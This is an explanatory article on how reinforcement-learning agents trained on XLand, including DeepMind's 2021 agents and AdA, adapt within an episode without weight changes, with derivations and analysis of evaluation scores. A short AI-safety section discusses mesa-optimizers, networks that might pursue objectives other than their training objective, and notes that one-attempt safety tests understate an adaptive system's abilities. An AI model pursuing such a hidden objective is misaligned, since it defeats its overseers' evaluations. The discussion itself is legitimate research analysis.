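# In-context adaptation in agents trained on XLand and other open-ended task distributions

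## What it means for an agent to adapt within an episode

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, receives rewards, and learns over a long period of training to earn more of them. Training changes the agent's neural network, and the agent usually stops learning when training ends. With in-context adaptation, however, the agent gets better at a task it has not encountered before without any further change to its network.

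XLand is a simulated 3D world that generates billions of varied games for training agents. DeepMind introduced it in *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021). DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team trained the Adaptive Agent, or AdA, in a later version, XLand 2.0. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) presents AdA as an agent that improves over repeated attempts at an unfamiliar task. It is an open question how much such agents learn during those attempts and how much they rely on habits or ready-made answers acquired in training.

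### Policy, weights and memory

An agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into probabilities for its next action. In the XLand agents, a neural network computes the policy. Training adjusts the network's weights, which number about 353 million in the single-agent version of AdA. Memory, by contrast, consists of values that change as the agent acts. The 2021 XLand agents used a recurrent network, whose memory is a hidden state, a list of numbers that the network rewrites at every step and reads at the next. AdA uses a Transformer, whose memory is an attention context, a stored record of recent steps that the network can draw on when it computes the next action.

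*Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a compact way to write this down. The policy is $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, C_t)$, the probability of action $a_t$ given the current state $s_t$ and the context $C_t$. The context starts out empty, and each step adds the latest state, action and reward to it:

$$C_{t+1} = U(C_t, (s_t, a_t, r_t))$$

The weights $\theta$ have no time index. After training only $C$ changes, so any improvement that comes from experience of the task has to pass through $C$. (An XLand agent sees an image from its own position and never the full state, but the division between $\theta$ and $C$ is the same.)

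A task in XLand consists of a world (the terrain and the objects in it), a game (a goal for each player) and any co-players. XLand 2.0 adds production rules to the game. Each rule replaces the objects involved with others when a condition holds, for instance when a yellow sphere is near a black cube. The designers can show these rules to the player or hide them.

A trial is one attempt at a task. For AdA, it lasts between 10 and 40 seconds, or 75 to 300 steps. An episode is a series of trials on one task, and AdA's training episodes had between one and six trials. After each trial, the world resets to the same starting state, except that the agent may face a different direction. The agent keeps its memory until the episode ends. The 2021 agents had one trial per episode, so for them a trial and an episode are the same length.

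Older papers use "episode" and "trial" in other senses. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) reverses them, using "episode" for a single attempt and "trial" for the series of attempts on one task. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) uses "episode" much as the AdA team does, but in its slot-machine experiments a "trial" is one pull of an arm. It also says that the agent's policy "is fixed" after training, meaning only that the weights no longer change. The term is more useful in a narrower sense, for a policy that responds to the goal and the current scene but does not improve through experience of the task. An agent with frozen weights may or may not have a fixed policy in this sense.

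### How a network with frozen weights can learn

Suppose a network plays a slot machine with two arms, each of which pays out with its own unknown probability. At every step, the network receives its last action and the reward that followed. If it pulled the left arm and won, that input changes the hidden state so that the network is more likely to pull the left arm again. A run of losses on the left arm changes the hidden state so that the network is less likely to pull it. The weights stay the same throughout, because training has already set them so that the hidden state keeps a useful running record of wins and losses and the next action depends on that record.

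Wang and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on a bandit task for 20,000 episodes of 100 pulls, with new payout probabilities in each episode. They then set the learning rate to zero and tested the network on 300 new episodes. Averaged over the best five of 100 training configurations, the frozen network lost less reward to bad pulls than two standard hand-designed algorithms for the problem. When they removed one input, the reward from the previous step, and retrained the network, performance fell to chance. This is strong evidence that the improvement came from information arriving during the episode.

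Duan and colleagues describe two learning algorithms. A "slow" one adjusts the network's weights over the whole of training, and a "fast" one runs in the network's activations and adapts to the current task. They train the agent to maximize its total reward over all its attempts at a task, so exploring in an early attempt can be worthwhile if it leads to higher reward later. This is meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains on many tasks and keeps its memory between attempts at the same task, so that it acquires a way of learning. The reason to expect such a learner from training on many tasks is partly mathematical, since the best possible policy under uncertainty about the task has to use what it observes.

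*A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies in-context reinforcement learning by behaviour: the agent solves new tasks without parameter updates, by conditioning on context such as its history of actions and observations. The survey presents the idea that the network does this by running some reinforcement learning algorithm internally as a hypothesis, so a reader can accept that the behaviour occurs and still doubt this explanation.

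Researchers also use the division between weights and context well beyond game-playing agents. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) treats the familiar case, in which a language model picks up a pattern from a few examples in its prompt, as a narrow part of adaptation to context. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares context updates with weight updates as ways for language-model agents to adapt after deployment.

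### Two ways in which training selects

People often write that training "selects" agents that adapt. The word covers two processes that have little in common.

Gradient descent works on a single network, with no rival agents involved. After each batch of experience, the training algorithm calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the expected reward, then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that raises it. If the network comes to use past rewards, that is because a long series of small changes toward doing so each raised the expected reward.

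Population-based training trains several networks at once. In the version proposed in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017), each network learns by gradient descent, and the procedure compares their scores from time to time. A network that is doing badly gets the weights and hyperparameters (settings of the training process, such as the learning rate) of a better one. The procedure then alters the copied hyperparameters, and training continues. This is closer to selective breeding, but the random variation is in the hyperparameters, and the weights change only by copying and gradient descent. An ability to learn in context would therefore have to arise through gradient descent in at least one network before copying could spread it.

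The 2021 XLand agents were trained with both gradient descent and population-based training. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), DeepMind's Open-Ended Learning Team compared agents on validation tasks kept separate from the training tasks. One agent replaced another only if its normalised scores were at least as high at every percentile from the worst task up to the median, and higher at one or more. The agents also differed in the thresholds that decided which tasks they trained on, so population-based training was, in effect, also searching for a good mix of training tasks. Since these agents had one trial per task, neither process could reward improvement from one trial to the next, though both could reward learning within a trial. For AdA, the Adaptive Agents Team reports that it did not use population-based training in the earlier generations of agents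 that served as teachers, so gradient descent has to explain most of AdA's adaptation.

### Four explanations for the same success

Scores can show that an agent copes with a new task, perhaps better on the fifth attempt than on the first, but several quite different processes could produce the same scores. A small game makes these processes easier to separate. It is a simplified variant of "Wrong pair disappears", one of the tasks that the AdA team wrote by hand to test particular abilities. The goal is to hold a black cube, but the game starts with only a yellow sphere, a yellow pyramid and a purple sphere. Bringing the right two objects together replaces them with a black cube.

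If the rule is displayed and names the two spheres, the agent puts them together on its first attempt. If the displayed rule is changed to name the two yellow objects, it puts those together instead. A fixed policy can be this flexible because training has taught the agent to read goals and rules and act on them, but its fifth attempt will go no better than its first. A fixed policy can even appear to experiment. When the rule is hidden, an agent might push objects together in a set order until a cube appears, then repeat the same routine from the beginning in the next trial, without using anything it found in the last one.

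Suppose the rule is visible again, but the purple sphere is hidden behind a wall. The agent spends most of the first trial searching, and in the second it walks straight round the wall. Its score rises because it remembers where the sphere was, and its weights do not change, so this counts as within-episode adaptation. But the agent has learned only the location of an object. The maze experiment of Duan and colleagues has this form, with the layout and target fixed over several attempts. So do some of AdA's probe tasks, such as "Navigation: find the cube", which has no production rules.

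The third possibility is task identification. The rule is hidden, but the agent trained on thousands of games in which the cube came either from two objects of the same colour or from two of the same shape. It tries the yellow pair and nothing happens, so it tries the two spheres, and in every later trial it goes straight to them. One failure was enough because the weights already contained both solutions, and the agent only had to remember which one applied. From outside, this can look quick and clever. AdA's "Same signature" probe tasks are a natural place to look for task identification because they share one layout, one goal and the same number of hidden rules. A player cannot tell them apart at the start, even though one needs only a pair of matching colours and another needs all three rules in turn.

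*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) draws a related distinction for language models between task recognition, where a model identifies a familiar task from the general look of the examples and applies what it already knows, and task learning, where it learns a new mapping from inputs to labels from the examples themselves. This distinction applies only loosely to agents, because task recognition in language models does not depend on how inputs and labels are paired, whereas an agent may have to act and fail before it can tell which game it is in.

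Last, suppose that the cube appears only if the yellow sphere touches the pyramid first and the purple sphere second, and that order never mattered in any training game. The agent fails for a few trials, then succeeds and keeps following the right order. No stored solution fits, so it must have worked out something new. But if the objects always start in the same places, the agent may be repeating a sequence of movements that happened to work. Only rearranging the objects would show whether it had learned the rule.

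There is also no sharp line between identifying a task and learning a new kind of rule. XLand 2.0 can produce something much like the order rule by chaining two ordinary rules, so that the first contact turns the sphere into another object and the second contact uses that object. An agent that has practiced many chains might treat the order game as another chain. So a claim that a rule was of a new kind means little without a description of what the training games contained. A task's absence from training does not show that its rules are of a new kind. None of AdA's 1,000 test tasks was in the training set, but all of them came from the same distribution as the training tasks.

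Three of the four explanations involve real adaptation within the episode, but they differ in how far the ability should carry over to games unlike those in training. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026), a survey that traces the field up to AdA, argues that it is still hard to tell how far such capabilities are genuine meta-learning without precise definitions and measures.

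### Why the distinction matters for AI safety

If a system's behaviour depends on its experience since its memory was last empty, a safety test that allows one attempt per task measures only its starting point. AdA does better with more trials on over 80% of its test tasks, so its first attempts understate what it can do a few minutes later. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) raised the concern that training might produce a "mesa-optimizer", a network that itself optimises for some objective, possibly a different one from the objective used in training. Hubinger and colleagues thought that the work of Duan's and Wang's groups on agents that learn at run time seemed closer to producing mesa-optimizers than any other machine learning research of the time. But they count a system as an optimizer only if it searches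 internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system", and they treat this as a fact about internal structure rather than input-output behaviour. Because a score that rises from trial to trial is input-output behaviour, their definition implies, though they do not put it this way themselves, that learning at run time is not by itself evidence of an internally represented objective.

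## When training on many tasks favours an agent that learns

An agent trained on a single task gains little from learning during an episode, because its weights can store the whole solution. An agent trained on many tasks may gain more, because it does not know at the start of an episode which task it faces, and the early trials provide information about the task. Whether using that information earns more reward than ignoring it depends on the tasks, the number of trials and the agent's memory.

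### From the training objective to beliefs about the task

Write $p(m)$ for the probability that training presents task $m$, and $h_t$ for the history at step $t$, meaning every observation, action and reward since the episode began. The policy may depend on all of this, so it is written $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_m p(m)\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t \;\Big|\; m, \pi\Big]$$

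Here $H$ is the total number of steps across all trials in the episode. Wang and colleagues use this set-up, with a prior over tasks and a policy that depends on the full history. Duan and colleagues add a discount on later rewards, which does not affect the argument. The objective contains no bonus for exploring, but Hoppmann and Scholz describe the need to explore as implicit in adding up reward across trials.

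The agent never observes $m$ directly, but its history is evidence about it. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each task after that history:

$$b_t(m) \;\propto\; p(m)\, P(o_0 \mid m) \prod_{i=0}^{t-1} P(r_i, o_{i+1} \mid m, h_i, a_i)$$

Everything after $p(m)$ is the likelihood of the history under $m$, the probability that this task would have produced these observations and rewards in response to the agent's actions. The probabilities of the actions do not appear because the agent chose each action from its history without seeing $m$. They are therefore the same for every task and cancel when the task probabilities are scaled to sum to one. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) make the same point in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* by treating actions as interventions, so that only the world's responses to them count as evidence about the task.

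Now take an agent that has reached history $h_t$ and is considering action $a$. Across all the episodes in which this history occurs, the task is $m$ in a fraction $b_t(m)$ of them. The expected value of the action is therefore an average weighted by $b_t$:

$$Q(h_t, a) = \sum_m b_t(m)\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_t + V(h_{t+1}) \mid m, h_t, a\big], \qquad V(h_t) = \max_a Q(h_t, a)$$

Working backwards from the last step, after which $V$ is zero, gives the best action for every history. This policy is Bayes-optimal, meaning no other policy has a higher expected return given $p(m)$ and everything observed so far. The value of information needs no separate term because $V(h_{t+1})$ already reflects what the agent can do with the beliefs it will hold at the next step.

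An agent can act this way without remembering everything. In a bandit with independent arms, it only needs to remember the number of wins and losses on each arm, as Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) note in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. An XLand agent would need to remember more, because it sees only part of the world and has to keep track of the unseen part as well as the task.

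The training program draws a task, hides its identity from the agent and adjusts the weights according to reward, without ever calculating $b_t$. But Ortega and colleagues show that, over many episodes, the outcomes that follow a given history occur in the proportions that Bayes' rule predicts. A network that learns which actions yield the most reward after each history therefore approximates the Bayes-optimal policy, whether or not anything inside it resembles a list of probabilities. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) states that this result requires the network to be expressive enough and training to find the global optimum.

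On small problems, recurrent networks seem able to represent the optimal policy, and training seems to converge to it. Mikulik and colleagues trained recurrent networks on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandit tasks, all 20 steps long and with known optimal solutions. Over ten training runs per task, the networks' behaviour was almost indistinguishable from the optimum. Mikulik and colleagues warn that either condition may fail in more complex domains.

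Duan and colleagues had already found that reinforcement learning could fail to find a policy that their network was able to represent. On bandits with 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network earned an average total reward of 438.9, against 463.7 for an approximation to the Bayes-optimal policy. When they trained the same architecture to imitate that better policy, it performed equally well.

### Three pairs of objects

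Suppose a game has three pairs of objects, and only one pair is right. Bringing the right pair together earns a reward of 1, and trying a wrong pair ends the trial with no reward. Each pair is equally likely to be the right one, and the scene looks the same whichever it is. The right pair stays the same for the whole episode.

A policy that picks a pair at random succeeds with probability 1/3 in every trial. A learner also starts with a belief of 1/3 in each pair. If it tries pair A and fails, that failure has likelihood 0 if A is right and 1 if B or C is right, so its beliefs become 0, 1/2 and 1/2. If it succeeds, it simply repeats A. Its chance of success in the second trial is

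$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

By the third trial, the learner has either found the right pair or ruled out the other two, so it is certain to succeed. Over three trials, it earns two rewards on average, while the random policy earns one. Over six trials, the length of the longest episodes in AdA's training, the learner averages five rewards and the random policy two.

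With a single trial, both agents have an expected return of 1/3, so a zero-shot score cannot distinguish them, however many new games the test includes. Training on one-trial episodes of this game would not favour either agent, since remembering the outcome would never raise the return.

This depends on the rule that a wrong pair ends the trial. If the agent could continue after a mistake, it could make several attempts in one trial, and an agent that learned from its mistakes would finish sooner than one that kept repeating them.

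### When a fixed policy does as well

A learner has no advantage if the first observation identifies the task. If a displayed rule names the right pair, $b_0$ puts all its weight on one task, and a fixed policy that reads the rule succeeds in every trial. XLand 2.0 games with visible production rules therefore leave the agent less to learn than games with hidden ones.

The tasks must also require different actions. If the same pair won in every game and only the size of the reward varied, experience would change the agent's beliefs but not its best move. Duan and colleagues likewise argue that the agent has to act on its belief about the task "as long as different strategies are required".

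Memory also has to persist between trials. An agent that loses its memory after each trial begins the second trial with the same input as the first, so its chance of success is 1/3 again.

Finally, enough trials must remain for the agent to make up the reward it gives up by exploring. In the three-pair game it gives up nothing, because no first choice is better than any other. This changes if the game also has a button that always gives a reward of 1/2 and ends the trial. With one trial, the button is better, since a pair gives only 1/3 on average. With two trials, trying the pairs gives 1/3 + 2/3 = 1 on average, the same as pressing the button twice. With three trials, trying the pairs gives 2 on average and pressing the button gives 1.5. Longer episodes can therefore favour learning over a fixed habit even when the game and the agent's uncertainty stay the same.

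### When learning costs more than it earns

Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, worked out this trade-off for a bandit with two arms. One arm always pays 0. The other has an average payout $\mu$, which varies from episode to episode around −1 with standard deviation $\sigma_p$. Single pulls vary around $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma_l$. The agent has $T$ pulls. If it tries the uncertain arm $n$ times and then commits to whichever arm looks better, its expected total reward is

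$$-n + \mathbb{E}\big[(T-n)\,\mu\,P(\hat{\mu} > 0)\big]$$

where $\hat{\mu}$ is its estimate of $\mu$ after the $n$ pulls. Each exploratory pull costs 1 on average. The second term is what the uncertain arm brings in afterwards, weighted by the chance that the agent decides to use it.

Whether the agent should explore depends on the length of the episode. Suppose $\sigma_p = 1$ and a single pull reveals $\mu$ exactly. The uncertain arm is then better in about 16% of episodes, and knowing when to use it adds about 0.083 to the reward per remaining pull, averaged over all episodes. With ten pulls, exploring loses 1 on average and gains 9 × 0.083, or about 0.75, so the agent should never try the uncertain arm. With 100 pulls, the gain is about 8.2. Noisy pulls make exploration less attractive, because the agent needs more of them to estimate $\mu$.

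A fixed policy can thus be best for two reasons. The tasks may vary so little that the safe arm is nearly always right, or they may vary so much that knowing the task would be very valuable, but the agent cannot identify it in time to benefit. Lange and Sprekeler found a sharp boundary between settings that favour exploration and those that do not. Their formula leaves out policies that stop exploring after a few bad pulls. Such policies could do a little better, so the formula may understate how often learning is better than a fixed policy.

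They then trained recurrent networks across a grid of values for $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_l$. The networks explored roughly where the theory favours exploring. Where it favours a fixed choice, they took the safe arm every time, even in episodes where the other arm was better.

Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks close to the boundary, on the side where learning gives a higher expected return. The networks had different starting weights but the same tasks, architecture and objective. Some never tried the uncertain arm, while others explored and learned. The two strategies correspond to separate peaks in expected return, and gradient descent can settle on the lower one. So proving that a learner would get a higher return does not establish that any particular trained network is a learner.

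Lange and Sprekeler saw similar behaviour in a small maze with a modest reward at a fixed place and larger rewards at places that changed between episodes. Networks trained on short episodes kept walking to the modest reward, while those trained on longer ones searched for the larger rewards. Performance fell when test episodes were shorter or longer than those in training. AdA trained on episodes of different lengths, and *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* lists trial and time information among the agent's inputs. Both should make this problem less severe for AdA, at least for episode lengths within its training range.

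### How much memory a good score requires

The Bayesian derivation describes the best possible policy, and trained agents fall short of it. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, asks what must be true of an agent that merely does well on average. The proof turns prediction into bets. In the simplest case, the agent chooses between two options whose chances of success are $u$ and $1-u$. Let $d = |u - \tfrac{1}{2}|$ measure how lopsided the bet is, and let $w$ be the probability that the agent picks the worse option. Its regret, the fraction of the best achievable success rate that it gives up, is

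$$\delta = w \cdot \frac{4d}{1+2d}$$

If the better option succeeds 90% of the time, $d$ is 0.4 and the regret is about 0.89$w$. An agent with a regret of 5% on such bets therefore picks the worse option less than 6% of the time.

Suppose two histories call for opposite bets at these odds but leave the agent's memory in the same state. The agent must then bet the same way after both, so its two error probabilities add up to 1 and its average regret is about 44%. To keep its regret low, it must store the two histories differently. If the better option succeeded only 55% of the time, confusing the histories would give an average regret of only about 9%. To score well, the agent therefore mainly needs to remember distinctions that make a large difference to success.

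This is stronger than the older result in that it applies to agents that are not optimal and whose choices are partly random. Nayebi also states its limits. Low regret only forces an agent to keep the distinctions that the tasks test. And in the version for fully visible environments, where the agent's choices reveal an approximate model of how the world works, goals that involve a single attempt do not require an accurate model. A high score on a set of tasks can show that the agent's memory separates the situations in those tasks, but not what the agent would do with a task from outside the set.

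### The finite-pool problem

In practice $p(m)$ is often a stored list. XLand 2.0 allows more than $10^{40}$ tasks, but AdA's training tasks came from a large pool sampled in advance. If the pool holds $N$ tasks, then $b_t$ is a list of $N$ probabilities. An agent can earn the highest possible return through task identification, which requires only a good solution to each task and an efficient way to work out which one it faces.

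The learner in the three-pair game is such an agent, with $N = 3$. It learns within the episode by ruling out answers it already had from training. The same process works with a larger pool of tasks. Thirty yes-or-no outcomes are enough to single out one task in a billion if each halves the remaining candidates.

A fixed pool of training tasks can remove the need to explore. If each task has its own layout, the agent may be able to identify the task from its first observation, even though the rules are hidden. The best policy then carries out the memorized solution without experimenting first.

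Return on the pool also doesn't measure behaviour outside it. Suppose the three-pair game always contained a fourth pair, which was never the right one in training. One agent tries A, B and C in order and, if all three fail, starts again at A. Another tries them in the same order, then tries whatever is left. In training, one of the first three pairs always works, so the two agents behave identically and earn the same return. If the fourth pair is the right one, only the second agent finds it.

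The Bayesian formula gives no basis for choosing between them, because after three failures the history has probability zero under every stored task, and scaling the probabilities means dividing zero by zero. The agent's behaviour then depends on how its network generalises, as Ortega and colleagues note of inputs that never occurred in training. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes a related weakness in Bayes-optimal agents, which act in a new situation as if they knew exactly how uncertain to be. The paper proposes changes to training that make agents behave differently when they lack knowledge.

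### Limited capacity and inductive bias

A large pool of tasks could still favour a general procedure, even though the return does not distinguish it from a set of stored solutions, because capacity and training affect which policies a network learns. Storing $N$ separate solutions takes up capacity that grows with $N$, whereas a procedure such as trying untried pairs and repeating whatever works takes up the same amount for any number of tasks. Training also revisits each task less often as the pool grows, so it reinforces weight changes that help on many tasks much more often than changes that help on only one.

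Ortega and colleagues give this reply some theoretical support. They list the network's inductive bias (its tendency to generalise in some ways rather than others), its memory capacity and the optimiser among the factors that determine which solution training produces. They also show that shared structure reduces the number of mappings from histories to behaviour that a network has to learn. In the worst case, where nothing is shared, that number grows exponentially with episode length.

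Still, the reply depends on how networks happen to behave, and each step could fail. A network with little capacity might learn only a fixed habit. It might also store a solution for each family of tasks and use experience only to fill in the details, which would work for new tasks within those families but not outside them. Training also does not reliably find the most compact solution. When Mikulik and colleagues compared trained memory with an optimal agent's beliefs, they suspected that the networks were keeping details the optimal agent discards. Experiments that vary the number of training tasks are needed to determine how large a pool must be before a network learns a general procedure.

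### Why unseen tasks call for adaptation

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, show that a finite training set creates a further mismatch. Their example is a robot that must find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the window of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that marks the right enclosure. In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so relying on the map earns the most reward. If it misreads the maps in new zoos more than 5% of the time, it would do better to look through the windows.

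The map contains all the information the robot needs, so in the ordinary sense nothing is hidden. But the training zoos are too few to settle how to read every possible map, and for a robot with that limited experience the otters' location in a new zoo is uncertain. Ghosh and colleagues express this as an expected return over all the environments $M$ that are consistent with the training data $D$:

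$$J_{\text{test}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big]$$

Each $M$ is a complete hypothesis about how the environment works, including in situations the agent has not met. The equation has the same form as the training objective with which the Bayesian derivation began, so the same reasoning applies. The best policy for unseen situations generally uses its history, because what happens in the episode is evidence about which $M$ is true. (The result assumes that the prior over environments is correct.)

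Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea on images of clothing. The agent guesses an image's label, loses a point for each wrong guess and continues until it is right. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm produced a policy that always gives the same answer to the same image. This works perfectly on the training images, but if the agent's first guess on a new image is wrong, it repeats that guess indefinitely. An agent that rules out each wrong label after trying it scored the same on the training images and much better on new ones.

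Suppose an agent's training supports three labels for a new image, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the agent guesses until it is right. If it tries the labels from most to least likely and rules out each one that fails, it makes 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 wrong guesses on average. If it always gives the most likely label, it never succeeds in 40% of cases. A policy with no memory can avoid repeating the same wrong answer forever by guessing at random. The best such policy chooses each label in proportion to the square root of its probability and makes about 1.7 wrong guesses on average.

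Adaptation would have helped on the new images, but training did not reward it, because an agent that has mastered its training images never has to recover from a mistake. Hidden rules in XLand 2.0 can create this kind of uncertainty during training, as long as the agent cannot recognise the individual tasks.

However, an agent can do better on unseen tasks without learning within the episode. Ghosh and colleagues also built an algorithm called LEEP, which trains several policies on overlapping subsets of the training levels, penalises disagreement between them and combines them into one. They tested it on four games from Procgen, a benchmark of procedurally generated video games, with 200 training levels per game. On new levels, it beat a standard algorithm in three of the games and matched it in the fourth. The theory behind LEEP assumes policies without memory, so its gains can come from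 giving some probability to several actions when the training data don't determine which one is right.

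## What the 2021 XLand agents did on tasks they had never seen

DeepMind's first XLand agents had a single two-minute attempt at each new task and could see the goal throughout, so an agent that interpreted the goal well could earn plenty of reward even with a fixed policy. The 2021 results are good evidence that the agents could handle a very wide range of new games, but much weaker evidence that they learned anything while playing.

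### Worlds, goals and co-players

An XLand world is a walled rectangular arena. A program builds it from tiles, including ramps to higher floors, and places movable objects in it. Each object is a black, purple or yellow cube, sphere, pyramid or slab. Each player carries either a freeze gadget, which holds an object still for five seconds, or a tagging gadget, which removes an object or player for three seconds and then returns it to its starting place. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* reports more than $10^{16}$ distinct layouts for arenas of 9 by 9 tiles alone.

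A goal is a logical formula made of predicates, which are statements about the current scene that are either true or false, such as "the black cube is on the red floor". Most concern whether one thing is near, on, holding or seeing another. In the test games, a goal offers up to three options, and each option lists up to three predicates that must all be true at once. One goal might be to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one, or else to see the opponent. If $\phi_{ij}(s)$ is 1 when predicate $j$ of option $i$ is true in state $s$ and 0 when it is false, the reward is

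$$r_g(s) = \max_i \min_j \phi_{ij}(s)$$

The minimum is 1 only if every predicate in an option is true, and the maximum is 1 if at least one option has all its predicates true. The agent receives this reward at every step, and an episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes in real time. Its total reward is the number of steps on which its goal was satisfied. An agent that takes 40 seconds to satisfy its goal and then keeps it satisfied gets a total of 600.

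The test games have one or two co-players, each with a goal that the agent cannot see. Hide and seek can be defined with two short goals, one player seeing the other and the other not being seen. With about 200 predicates available, there are more than $10^{37}$ possible two-player games. What the agent should do also depends on how the co-player behaves. If both players want to hold either a purple or a yellow sphere, and the co-player takes the purple one, the agent should go for the yellow.

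Daniel Kokotajlo shared the work on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, in a post titled *DeepMind: Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play*. One reply objected that the virtual laws of physics were always the same, so the agents were general only with respect to geometry and the wording of the goal. Kokotajlo answered that humans also evolved under a single set of physical laws. But the objection is a strong one when applied to learning within an episode. This first version of XLand has no production rules, so there is no hidden pair of objects to discover. At the start of an episode, the agent is mainly uncertain about where things are and how the other players will behave.

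### An agent that sees its goal but not its reward

At each step, the agent receives a colour image from its own position, readings of the forces on any object it is holding, and its goal. The reward determines how the weights change during training, but the agent never observes it.

The slot-machine players of Wang and colleagues could not have learned which arm was better without seeing the reward. An XLand agent can manage without it because its goal defines success and it can see in the image whether the goal has been met. But it has to make that judgement itself, since it cannot try things until a reward arrives and then stop.

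The agent's memory is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of recurrent network that can retain information over many steps. The LSTM summarises the agent's observations but does not receive the goal. A separate goal-attention module then uses the goal to pick out the relevant parts of that summary. Besides being rewarded for success, the network was trained directly to recognise it by predicting which predicates in its goal were currently true.

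The goal-attention module estimates how much reward the agent would earn by pursuing each option until the end of the episode. It makes a similar estimate for the goal as a whole. An agent that is free to choose can do at least as well as one that is restricted to a single option, so the best achievable values satisfy

$$V^*(g) \geq \max_i V^*(g_i)$$

where $g_i$ is the goal with only option $i$. The designers built this relationship into the network. When the estimate for one option rises above the estimate for the whole goal, the module switches to the internal state associated with that option.

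DeepMind trained five successive generations of agents on tasks matched to their current ability, using population-based training to adjust the match. It reports that each agent in the last generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million different tasks, which is more than 800 years of play at 900 steps every two minutes.

### What the headline scores measure

The team tested the agents on 11,746 tasks whose games and worlds it had kept out of training. The best fifth-generation agent earned some reward in 95% of them, including every task that a human could solve. Nearly all the others required something a human player could not do either, such as making an opponent hold a particular object, and in one task a simulation bug had put a required object out of reach.

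This is a low bar, since one rewarding step out of 900 is enough. An agent from the second generation already earned some reward in 91% of the tasks while playing many of them badly. For a better measure of skill, the team used a normalised score, which compares the agent with other trained agents on the same goal:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{perf}(\pi \mid g)}{\max_{\pi'} \text{perf}(\pi' \mid g)}$$

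Here $\text{perf}(\pi \mid g)$ is the average reward that agent $\pi$ earns on goal $g$ across worlds when it faces the combination of co-players and opposing goals that is worst for it. The maximum is over mixtures of agents from a reference set, where a mixture uses each agent with some fixed probability. This maximum is the value of a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its own mixture.

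The fifth-generation agent scored at least 82% on nine tenths of the goals (its 10th-percentile score), and its median was 112%. The chart in DeepMind's announcement gives slightly lower figures, 94% for participation (the share of tasks where the agent earned any reward) and 110% for the median. The second-generation agent had scored 23% at the 10th percentile and 79% at the median, so the later generations improved their scores far more than their participation.

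An agent can score above 100% because the reference set is fixed and does not include the agent being tested. The set contains a player that never moves, a player that acts at random, and agents from earlier stages of the project, some of which had trained only on simpler games. If the best mixture of these players earns 400 on some goal, an agent that earns 448 scores 112%, even if a perfect player would earn 800.

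The choice of reference agents also affects comparisons between types of game. The agent's normalised scores were higher on competitive games, on goals with many predicates, and on goals that required several changes to the world before any reward was possible. The Open-Ended Learning Team concludes that its agents improved most on the most challenging tasks. The scores support this relative to the older reference agents, but perhaps partly because those agents were especially poor at such tasks.

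Researchers who discussed the work at the time differed in how impressive they found it. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, in an explainer excerpted in *What I Read* (2021), called it "an entirely unprecedented level of generality for a reinforcement-learning agent". Kokotajlo compared it to GPT-1, the first of OpenAI's GPT language models, as a proof of concept that larger systems might build on. Meulemans, Lindner and Dorner, in *Proposal: Scaling laws for RL generalization*, described the agents as "behaving somewhat competently" and proposed experiments on how generalisation depends on the complexity of the problem. All of these assessments are compatible with the agents having a fixed policy.

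### Switching between options

Total reward does not show how an agent reached its goal, so the team also examined individual episodes. In one, the agent can meet its goal in any of three ways. The first is to put a black pyramid near a yellow sphere, and the third is to put the pyramid on an orange floor. The sphere starts behind the agent, out of sight.

The agent picks up the pyramid and looks for a way to the orange floor. At this point, the network's value for the whole goal is closest to its value for the third option. About two and a half seconds into the episode, the yellow sphere comes into view, and the estimated value of the first option jumps. The agent gives up on the orange floor and takes the pyramid to the sphere, then stays close and keeps both objects in view.

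The team suggests that this flexible behaviour hints at intentional decisions about which option to pursue. But the goal already included the sphere as an option, so the agent learned only where the sphere was. A fixed policy that chooses the nearest visible option would make the same switch.

1a3orn found this case much less impressive because the designers had built the network specifically to handle goals of the form "this or that". The criticism is fair about the source of the ability, since the designers supplied the idea of comparing options and switching to the better one. But the network still had to learn what each option was worth in a new scene.

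### An accidental ramp

In the second case, the agent has to get near a purple pyramid on a higher floor, and no ramp leads up to it. The program that generated the training worlds never produced this situation, because it always connected the floors with ramps.

The agent first moves around the raised block, then starts throwing objects about. After roughly five seconds, a slab lands with one end on the upper floor, and the agent freezes it in place. A moment later, the pyramid comes into the agent's view, with the slab forming a ramp toward it. The network's estimate of future reward rises sharply, and the agent walks up the slab to the pyramid.

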